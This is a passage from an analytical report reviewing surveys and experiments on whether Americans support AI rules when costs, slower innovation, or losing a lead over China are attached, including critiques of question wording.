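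A survey for Fathom, a nonprofit that wants outside experts to have a larger role in overseeing AI, came closer to this design. Forbes Tate Partners, a public affairs firm, questioned 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated how important 20 principles were for a good future with AI, then rated principles with a drawback attached. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86% still called verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said the same of accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Fathom concludes that support "barely moved".

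That conclusion is less well supported than it seems. The same people gave both ratings in one survey, and those who had just called accountability very important may have wanted to stay consistent. They could also rate every principle as important without having to choose between them. And liability risk for companies is hardly a drawback of accountability, since many people take accountability to mean making companies pay for harm.

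Child safety was the most popular principle among Fathom's respondents, with 90% calling it very important, but they were much less united on whether to delay products for it. They split between requiring companies to verify that products are safe for children before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. Axios reports that support for international cooperation also fell, from 47% to 34%, when it required the United States to cede control.

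### A cost with no size

"Even if it slows innovation" is a weak test of support because it leaves out how much innovation would slow and who would lose. A respondent may imagine a chatbot released a month late or a decade without new cancer drugs. Respondents can also assume that the losses would fall on technology companies.

Many respondents may not see slower innovation as a drawback. In September 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. For them, slowing AI down is a second advantage of a rule. Their support shows that they prefer caution, but it is little evidence of what they would give up for it. The 20% who chose fewer rules in the Change Research poll are probably closer to the share who value speed than to the share who would reject a rule if they had to give something up for it.

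Change Research also did not say how much the risk from AI would rise with fewer rules or fall with strict ones. Voters might accept a larger cost than they do now if they heard that a rule would prevent a likely disaster. So giving an exact cost would not make the question fair unless it also stated how much the rules would reduce the risk.

The Program for Public Consultation came closest to mentioning a price in its survey of July and August 2025. The survey asked about a proposal to require tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read arguments for and against the proposal before giving their opinion. One opposing argument was that testing "would cost money for AI businesses that would then pass the costs onto consumers", that so much caution would hurt innovation, and that people could lose many possible benefits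 of AI. Respondents had already read about some of those benefits in the introduction, including life-saving drugs and several trillion dollars of growth.

Of those surveyed, 60% found this argument convincing, but 79% went on to favour the proposal. At least 39% therefore did both, which suggests many people accept that regulation has a cost and want it anyway. How convincing people found the argument also does little to explain who opposed the tests. Republicans were the most likely to find it convincing (65%) and to favour the proposal (84%), while independents were the least likely to do either (53% and 63%).

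Income mattered somewhat more. Support was 72% among people earning less than $30,000 a year and 87% among those earning more than $150,000. Poorer respondents may have worried more about prices, but education could equally explain the pattern, since support rose from 75% of people with no education beyond high school to 93% of those with a postgraduate degree. Because the argument gave no amount, respondents could not judge whether the tests would add a few cents or hundreds of dollars to a bill.

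### Jobs count on both sides

A 2019 experiment shows why economic costs don't always reduce support for regulation. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) analysed this conjoint experiment, which had 932 respondents in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. Each respondent saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven features, including the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs, whether new jobs would appear, and how the algorithm treated private data.

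The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that respondents would prohibit an algorithm, in percentage points, compared with an algorithm without that feature. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Country | High risk of unemployment | New jobs | Collects data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
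| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3† | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9† | +4† |
| India | +7 | −7† | +8 | +2† |

(The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.)

Job losses increased support for restriction, and job gains reduced it. Ehret writes that the benefits outweigh the push to prohibit, but in the estimates job gains had the larger effect only in Britain and China. Job losses had a slightly larger effect in Germany and Chile, and the two effects were equal in India. The countries averaged fewer than 200 respondents each, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little.

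New jobs did not make up for other features that people found objectionable. Ehret estimated how respondents would treat an algorithm that created jobs and threatened few existing ones, but also discriminated, took data without consent and was impossible to understand. Respondents were no less likely than average to choose to prohibit it in any of the five countries, and in Germany they were more likely to. This somewhat resembles a trade-off over regulation, because prohibiting the algorithm means giving up the jobs it would create.

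Because this conjoint experiment forced respondents to choose between options, it cannot show how many wanted a ban. It also described the AI system's effects on jobs but gave no cost for any rule. All five samples came from online opt-in panels, and the Indian sample was mostly urban, educated men. Ehret gathered the data three years before ChatGPT's release, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion on frontier AI today.

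Its main lesson still applies to current polls. Pollsters who offer "growth" as the reason for fewer rules assume that voters expect to gain from AI's growth. Many voters may expect to lose their jobs to AI and see regulation as protection for their income. People in other countries also seem to think AI rules should protect the economy. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports a survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Asked to choose three things that AI regulation should protect, respondents put human rights first and economic well-being above technological innovation.

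### What would a household pay?

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something. A conjoint experiment can estimate it if one feature is a price. The researcher divides a rule's effect on people's choices by the effect of each dollar of cost. In the invented example from the first section, outside audits added 24 points compared with self-checks, and a cost of $100 a year subtracted 14 points, or 0.14 per dollar. Willingness to pay for outside audits would then be 24 / 0.14, or about $171 a year, assuming each dollar has the same effect.

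No estimate seems to exist of how support for frontier AI rules changes when they have a stated cost. Neither Ehret's conjoint experiment nor the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, which presented innovation as a competing purpose for the rules, included a price. When polls mention household bills, the expense often comes from AI itself. Navigator Research's *views of ai and data centers* tested two replies to an argument for building data centres, and both mentioned costs to consumers. The reply that accepted more building but said technology companies should pay their fair share had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for the reply that called for slowing or stopping construction.

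In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones estimates what a society ought to pay. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of one life in other policies, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, he finds that spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending partly on how well the spending works. In the United States, that is more than $10,000 a year per household. Nobody asked voters whether they believed in the 1% risk or would accept that cost, so the estimate is not evidence of public support.

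An experiment registered as *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026) could show whether facing a trade-off changes what people say they value. It has a planned 2,000 participants and runs until the end of 2026. Everyone rates the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in AI systems that manage road traffic. One group then chooses between systems that are better on one count and worse on another, while a control group reads a neutral description. Both groups then rate the three aims again. If the first group's ratings change more, importance ratings like Fathom's would be a poor guide to what people want once they have had to choose. However, the trial includes no monetary cost, and traffic management is very different from frontier AI.

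### The example of climate policy

Climate policy offers a better-measured comparison because researchers have tested support for it at stated prices for years. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, reports a conjoint experiment with about 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposed agreements varied in their monthly cost to the average household, how countries would share the costs, how many countries took part and the penalty for missing targets. In all four countries, support fell as the household cost rose. People also preferred agreements that shared costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets.

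Even a small stated cost can affect support for a policy. In a November 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans said they would support adding $1 a month to their electricity bill to combat climate change, but 68% opposed adding $10. Asking only whether they would combat climate change "even if it costs money" would not have shown that majority support disappeared somewhere between those amounts. In the same month, voters in Washington State rejected a fee on carbon emissions by about 57% to 43%, after oil companies spent heavily on a campaign against it.

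Combining policies can win back some support. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, in *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US* (2020), found that Americans were more favourable to climate plans that also included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. In Fathom's survey, 84% supported retraining programmes for workers, and majorities supported every other workforce policy it tested. An AI law that included retraining might likewise keep more of its support when voters heard its price, although nobody seems to have tested this.

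Voters' sensitivity to price probably carries over to AI, because it reflects household budgets more than anything particular to the climate. Their concern with who pays probably carries over too. Ehret notes that opinion on immigration, trade and the environment mixes material and moral motives much as opinion on AI does. A voter who would refuse to pay $10 a month for AI audits might readily accept them if developers paid.

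The dollar amounts from climate policy do not carry over to AI rules. A carbon tax works by making fuel and electricity more expensive, so households are meant to notice it. Audits and tests of frontier models would be paid for by a small number of developers. If those developers spent $1 billion a year on compliance and passed all of it on to American households, each household would pay about $8 a year, less than a single month of the charge that most people rejected for climate policy. Voters may accept the financial cost of such rules more easily than their other drawbacks.

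Losses from delay are harder to compare. A ban on more powerful models could hold back medicines or economic growth by years, and that loss could be far larger than the cost of any audit. Climate surveys offer little guidance because they ask people about paying now to prevent later harm, while a ban on frontier models would mean giving up benefits that nobody can yet measure. A useful survey would give respondents different possible delays, such as six months and five years, and name the treatment or service they would have to wait for.

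## Do voters put staying ahead of China above strict AI rules?

Opponents of strict AI rules also often argue that the rules would make America lose its lead over China. Most polls that make Americans choose between caution and keeping that lead find more support for caution. The margin ranges from 61 points in favour of caution to 8 points against it, and much of the variation seems to come from how each question describes the choice.

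### The race argument and its critics

The race argument holds only if strict rules slow American developers down, China will not adopt similar rules, and losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on AI, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri quotes similar warnings from Vice President JD Vance and OpenAI. He replies that clear rules can speed companies up, because uncertainty about liability paralyses them. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. One review found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. A duty to report serious incidents would probably delay an AI developer very little,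 whereas a ban on more powerful models would hold it back by design.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded that President Joe Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's 2023 measures on generative AI do require security assessments, the registration of algorithms and respect for "core socialist values", but the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri argues that fear of losing the race weakens regulation in China too, so each country's deregulation gives the other a reason to deregulate.

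Transformer replies differently, arguing that China is not in the same race. China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The evidence is mixed, because China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring AGI and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build it. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

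The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is China achieving global dominance. President Trump said in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to the South China Morning Post. Abiri argues that leads in AI are brief. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and says a few months' advantage cannot justify giving up lasting safeguards. He adds that unregulated American models would also give adversaries better tools for cyberattacks, propaganda and biological weapons.

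The two sides disagree most over whether a short lead can become permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI would give a decisive strategic advantage and that the survival of the free world was at stake. If he is right, a lead of a few months could matter more than almost any rule. If rivals can copy each advance within a year, as Abiri expects, strict rules would set the country back much less.

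Voters often hear that strict AI rules would help China overtake the US, without hearing the premises behind that claim. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer points out that technology companies also use this argument to seek government contracts and investment. The premises may still be true, but the companies' financial interest is a reason to check them carefully.

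### How much the lead matters on its own

Most Americans say that leading in AI is important when pollsters ask about that alone. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72% rated US leadership at least a 6 and 37% rated it a 10. The answers were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader.

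*What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, found that 43% called US leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it "somewhat" important. The 43% is not directly comparable with RAND's 72%, because RAND counted everyone above the midpoint of the scale, while the Pew figure excludes the "somewhat" group.

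| Cut-off | RAND, spring 2025 | Pew, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest answers | 44% (9 or 10) | 43% (extremely or very important) |
| Any clear importance | 72% (6 or more) | 77% (at least somewhat important) |

The scales don't match exactly, but the results are close with similar cut-offs. They don't suggest that Americans cared less in 2026 than in 2025 about staying ahead of China.

RAND asks whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a "must-win" contest and answers with "a resounding yes". This answer goes beyond its evidence, because a respondent could have given American leadership a 10 and still thought safety tests mattered more.

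Voters can want both to stay ahead of China and to have strict AI rules. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, 65% said that trying to preserve the lead over China was worthwhile, and 62% chose strict rules even if they slowed innovation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% supported both, and the true share is probably higher. A CBS News poll likewise found that people want both to slow AI down and to outpace China. Voters can consistently support strict rules and staying ahead of China if they don't believe that rules slow developers down.

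*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which more people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' jobs are threatened by AI, commissioned the poll. Its results fit the other surveys, but we can't tell from them which goal respondents would choose if they had to pick one.

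### When voters have to choose

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025 what the top priority for US policy on AI development should be. Of these voters, 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". Fox rotated the order of the options, so the gap is not due to one always being read first.

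The wording also favours caution in other ways. "Careful" is a positive word, and few people would reject careful development without a reason. Voters were not told that it would let China take the lead, so they could choose it while expecting America to stay ahead. The option does not mention strict rules either, and some voters may have taken it to mean that companies would be careful. When Fox asked the same voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

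Change Research came closer to testing the race argument in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. It asked them to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China, and made clear that America might lose that lead under stricter rules. A majority still chose stricter rules, according to Swartz. Among Republicans, more favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz's article gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear from it. Change Research keeps the figures in a data portal that requires registration.

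Responses to a similar question were much closer. Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters online on 9–10 March and asked which was the bigger risk. Letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, while 33% chose strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader" and 23% were not sure. The wording favours the race argument because it mentions a possible harm from strict rules but none from limited ones. Even so, more voters chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, and their 10-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

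In one such poll, in May 2024, the research company Public First asked over 2,000 adults whether the United States should put staying at the technological frontier first, or responsible development even if countries like China took the lead. ITIF's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) reports that 43% chose the frontier and 35% responsible development. The question again gave a drawback only for the cautious option. ITIF, a think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, partnered in the survey through its Center for Data Innovation. Public First also found majority support for making AI companies legally liable and for requiring them to disclose details of their models. Those majorities may have included people who put the frontier first, or they may have come entirely from other respondents, so the 43% can't be read as opposition to every rule.

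### The earlier "better us than China" polls

The AI Policy Institute had tested the "better us than China" argument before either of these polls. In September 2023, it commissioned YouGov to put the argument to 1,118 Americans in five questions. A majority rejected it each time, according to Vox. In one question, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. This question did mention a drawback of restrictions, though voters may mind less if companies fall behind than if the whole country does.

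The institute's poll of June 2024, with 1,040 respondents, was less balanced. TIME reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who feared China had a reason to choose it, even though the question was meant to set caution against beating rivals.

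A second question in that poll had a similar problem. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Under the first option, no rival would get the technology, so voters who chose it did not have to accept a Chinese lead. American testing rules probably could not ensure that outcome.

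In the same month, a conservative group, America's New Majority Project (2024), asked about AI policy before and after raising the threat from China. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Respondents then read that slowing development could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader in AI. Asked whether a Chinese lead or rapid development at home posed the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose a Chinese lead. Support for limits then fell to 50%, and support for rapid development rose to 33%.

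The 16-point fall suggests that the race argument can move opinion, at least when respondents see no counterargument. But every respondent read the statement about China, so some may have changed their answer because they could tell what interested the pollster. A randomised test would measure the effect better.

The poll also shows why a question about risk is a poor substitute for one about policy. While 43% of respondents saw a Chinese lead as the greater danger, only 33% chose rapid development, so at least 10% feared a Chinese lead more but did not choose that option.

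| Poll | For caution or rules | For speed or the lead | Would caution cost the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (Vox), September 2023 | 67% | 14% | Companies might fall behind |
| Public First, May 2024 | 35% | 43% | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute (TIME), June 2024 | 50% | 23% | No, the US would stop every country |
| America's New Majority Project, June 2024, second answer | 50% | 33% | It could, according to the text shown first |
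| Fox News, December 2025 | 80% | 19% | Not stated |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 (bigger risk) | 43% | 33% | It might |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Majority | Not published | It might |

None of these questions is fully balanced. Fox gave voters no reason to reject caution, while Public First and Napolitan mentioned a downside only for caution or rules. The results also tend to match the views of the organisations behind them. The widest margin for caution in a question that mentions falling behind comes from a group that wants more regulation, and the only result favouring speed comes from a survey conducted with a group that wants faster innovation.

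Naming China as the winner probably reduces support for caution. Across the questions that mention a possible loss of the lead and have a published percentage, support for caution ranges from 35% to 67%. In Gallup's 2025 survey, reported by Vigers and Lall, 80% chose to keep the rules when the question mentioned slower development but no rival. The surveys differ in date and wording, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A fairer question would state a downside of each option, for example strict rules even if China takes the lead, or fewer rules even if a serious accident becomes more likely.

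### Party and age

Republicans care more than Democrats about keeping the US lead in AI, but most still favor careful development. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, called US leadership extremely or very important. Change Research found a similar gap in March 2025, when 80% of Republicans, 61% of independents and 53% of Democrats called preserving the lead worthwhile. In the December Fox News poll, majorities in every group chose careful development, although Republicans, men and conservatives were more willing than others to forge ahead.

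Differences by age are even larger. Pew found that 26% of adults under 30 thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead, compared with 37% of those aged 30–49, 51% of those aged 50–64 and 56% of those aged 65 and over. Yet older people also worry most about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, compared with 41% of those under 35.

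This combination may explain why two Fox polls found opposite age patterns. In December 2025, when the alternative to caution was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely to choose caution than those aged 65 and over. In May 2026, when the alternative was promoting innovation rather than staying ahead of China, the oldest voters were more protective than the youngest. Older voters seem willing to accept speed to beat China but not to promote innovation. The evidence is only suggestive, because the polls used different samples and wording, and results for age groups have large margins of error.

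### Where the fear of China comes from

RAND infers that worry about a Chinese lead in AI reflects broad feelings of rivalry with China more than knowledge of AI. It compared respondents by how familiar they said they were with AI applications, after adjusting for sex, education and age. Those who felt more familiar were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. They did rate American leadership as more important, which RAND interprets as a desire for America to seize AI's opportunities.

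The inference is reasonable, but the finding alone supports it only weakly. People rated their own familiarity, and feeling familiar with ChatGPT is different from knowing what a Chinese lead would mean for security. The flat result would also appear if politicians' warnings had reached AI users and non-users equally well.

Pew's results on which country is ahead support the same conclusion. In June 2026, 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were equal, and 33% were not sure. Using chatbots evidently did not lead people to put China ahead, since 36% of both users and non-users did so. The main difference was that non-users were more often unsure (38%, compared with 28% of users).

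The answers resemble what Americans say about China's power in general. Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026), scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report that most Americans think their country's global influence is declining and that nearly two-thirds think China's power equals or exceeds that of the United States. Someone with that view could easily assume that China leads in AI too, without comparing the two countries' AI models.

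In the Pew survey, the groups most likely to say China is ahead in AI were the least likely to call American leadership important. Believing that China is ahead does not seem to make people want to race.

| Group | China is more advanced | US is more advanced | US lead extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |
| Republicans | 30% | 17% | 54% |
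| Democrats | 43% | 9% | 34% |

Hostility to China matches the pattern better. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Remain Critical of China* (2024), 59% of Republicans called China an enemy, compared with about 3 in 10 Democrats. Older people were generally more critical of China than younger ones, and 61% of adults aged 65 and over had a very unfavourable view of it. Republicans and older people are also the groups that now care most about leading in AI. Different people answered the questions about China and about AI leadership, so the match between groups does not prove that hostility causes the wish to lead.

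Voters' hostility towards China may be softening. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted on 1–7 May 2026 for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. The largest group saw China as a competitor, and 69% wanted to work with it where interests align, more than double the share who had said something similar three years earlier. The alternative was to try to stop China "at every turn", which is easy to reject. Voters' top worries about the relationship were cyberattacks and economic dependence on China.

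A voter who fears cyberattacks has a reason to want some AI rules. Gallup found in 2025 that 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. Support was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats, although Republicans are usually more sceptical of regulation. The widest party gap in the institute's June 2026 poll was also on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported.

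The AI Policy Institute has sometimes understated voters' concern about falling behind China. When it released results from its 2023 survey, its director, Daniel Colson, said that voters were concerned about AI's advance "but not about the U.S falling behind China". The same release reported that 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, while 9% wanted to let it continue. Some of the 73% may have feared misuse more than competition, but the result suggests that voters were not indifferent to China's progress.

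Many Americans also believe that China will not restrain itself. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Half of the respondents in the same poll still wanted limits on AI development in the US after considering the threat of a Chinese lead. Distrust of China may reduce support for international cooperation, which only a minority backed in Fathom's survey, more than it reduces support for domestic rules.

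## Does hearing about a race with a rival change opinions?

Politicians who use the race argument expect it to change minds, but a poll that asks people to choose between AI rules and keeping the lead over China cannot show whether it does. The April 2026 survey that Swartz describes shows which goal more people put first, but not how many would have answered differently if the question had not mentioned China.

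A randomised message test is needed to tell whether hearing about a race with a rival changes opinions, and it must include a comparison group that reads nothing about the race. The 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project did not include such a test.

### The 2018 arms-race experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report a randomised test of messages about an AI race on 2,000 American adults. YouGov ran the survey in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, so the percentages are now historical. Good Ventures and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund paid for the research.

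All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning. They also read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. The control group read nothing more, while the other three groups each read one further message.

The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The arms-race message warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war. The "common humanity" message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in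 the history of civilisation but could also do good if people managed it properly.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

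| Message after the shared text | Invest in military AI: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risks of an arms race | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message, which was closest to the race argument, did not raise support for military investment. The only statistically significant effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the message about the risks of an arms race lowered that support.

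The report puts the decrease at "27%" but gives no unit. Agreement fell by only 3 points, from 49%, and disagreement rose by 6, so the figure cannot mean percentage points. It may be a proportional change in the average answer. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), the published tables imply that the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or about 31%, leaving out people who answered "I don't know". But a proportional change means little on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. The report's summary describes the result better, saying that the message "slightly decreases" support.

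Even this small effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the tables puts it at 0.19 points on the five-point scale, give or take about 0.16. Testing three messages on two statements also meant six comparisons with the control group, so even if no message had any effect, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test. Apart from the quotation, the common humanity message used the same words as the risks message, yet its readers supported military investment as much as the control group did. Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the warning, or the apparent effect of the risks message may have been due to chance.

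Respondents' answers to one statement barely predicted their answers to the other, with a correlation of −0.05 (0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that the correlation ranged from −0.01 for the common humanity group to −0.12 for people who read about the risks of an arms race.

Support for military investment and support for cooperation had a correlation near zero, and Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many respondents did not see the two policies as mutually exclusive. That is plausible, but respondents who tend to agree with any statement, or who answer without having a real opinion, could also have hidden a real conflict between the policies. The report also says that 29% of those who favoured cooperation agreed with military investment. That figure is hard to reconcile with such a weak correlation, because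 about 48% of the whole sample agreed with military investment.

### A control group that knew about the race

The experiment cannot show how hearing about a race affects opinion, because the control group had read about one too. If the shared text raised support for military investment by 10 points, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the increase. The experiment tested only whether one more paragraph changed the opinions of people who had already read about an arms race.

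The questionnaire also asked people to rate the importance of five dangers, drawn at random from a list of thirteen, and 766 of the 2,000 respondents were asked about a US–China arms race. The description they read was almost identical to the warning in the risks message. The report prints this question before the experiment, so these people probably read the description first, whichever group they were in. If so, that would have reduced the measured effect of the risks message.

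Many Americans also thought highly of Chinese AI already, so a memo suggesting that China might win would not have surprised many of them. In another part of the survey, a random half of respondents rated American AI research and the other half rated China's. In the first group, 46% said American research was above average or the best in the world, while 53% of the second group said the same of China's.

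With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 5 or 6 points in agreement. But the nationalist message probably had no large effect on support for military spending, at least among people who had just read about the race.

### No comparable test of civilian rules

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 randomly assigns people to see a message about China and then measures their support for rules on civilian AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment varied the purpose and design of the rules but not what a rival was doing.

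In two informal online tests with about 40 participants each, people imagined being president during a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough. In one test, the crisis did not detectably change support for international cooperation. In the other, participants who had read about the crisis thought US–China agreements on AI were somewhat more likely. This is very weak evidence because, with about 20 people in each group, chance alone can produce a 30-point gap in the share who agree with something. Neither test measured support for domestic rules.

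Opinion on military spending is a poor substitute for opinion on civilian AI rules, because a voter may think that China's progress justifies a larger Pentagon budget but not the release of untested chatbots. A study of civilian rules would need three groups: one that reads nothing about a race, one that reads that rules will let China catch up, and one that reads only that rules slow innovation. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether people were responding to the rival or to the slower innovation. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably would take about 1,500 people per group.

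### Rivals and military AI

Researchers have studied the effect of rivals more closely for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In survey experiments on Americans' views of these weapons, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when respondents read that the weapons were more effective than others or would protect American troops (Horowitz 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*).

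*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student-run newspaper Colgate Maroon-News about a lecture by Horowitz, reports that people were more likely to support autonomous weapons after hearing that other nations were developing them. Horowitz told the audience that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries already have the technology. The article gives no percentages to show the size of the effect.

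This result does not contradict the 2018 experiment. Horowitz compared his messages with a version of the question that had no added context, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's control group had already read about a rival. The first mention of a rival may change opinions even if further arguments about it do not. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments also asked about different policies.

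The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only messages favourable to the weapons. She points out in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) that, without added context, 48% of his respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. She argues that he should also have tested messages about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. Horowitz replied that he wanted to see whether favourable messages could weaken the opposition Carpenter had found, and that he expected unfavourable ones to strengthen it. A test that used only messages about China would have the same limitation, because it could show that the race argument works on its own but not that it outweighs a warning about accidents.

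The kind of enemy may matter less than whether it has the technology. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent made no significant difference to support for autonomous weapons. Both versions included an enemy, so the experiment did not test how opinions change when people first learn that a rival has such weapons.

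*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of military AI, using more recent survey answers from 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Ipsos collected the data online in January 2026 for the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The survey is correlational, so it shows who supports military AI but not what would change their minds.

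Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. If fear of China drove support, people who distrust China should be more supportive. Distrust of Russia was weakly linked to greater support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, where the difference between complete trust and complete distrust corresponded to only about 0.3 points on the 7-point scale of support.

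General attitudes mattered more. Support for military AI rose by 0.45 points with each additional point of belief that AI benefits society, and by 0.17 points with each additional point of approval for the use of military force. These results are some evidence against the idea that rivalry with China is the main source of support. However, the survey measured whether people think China behaves responsibly in the world, and a person can distrust China without believing it is ahead in AI.

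People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. They suggest that some people may want their own military to have a dangerous technology because they expect other countries to get it. Other respondents may simply see AI as powerful, in both helpful and harmful ways. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that people who fear AI don't necessarily want their own country to hold back.

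### What research on foreign threats predicts

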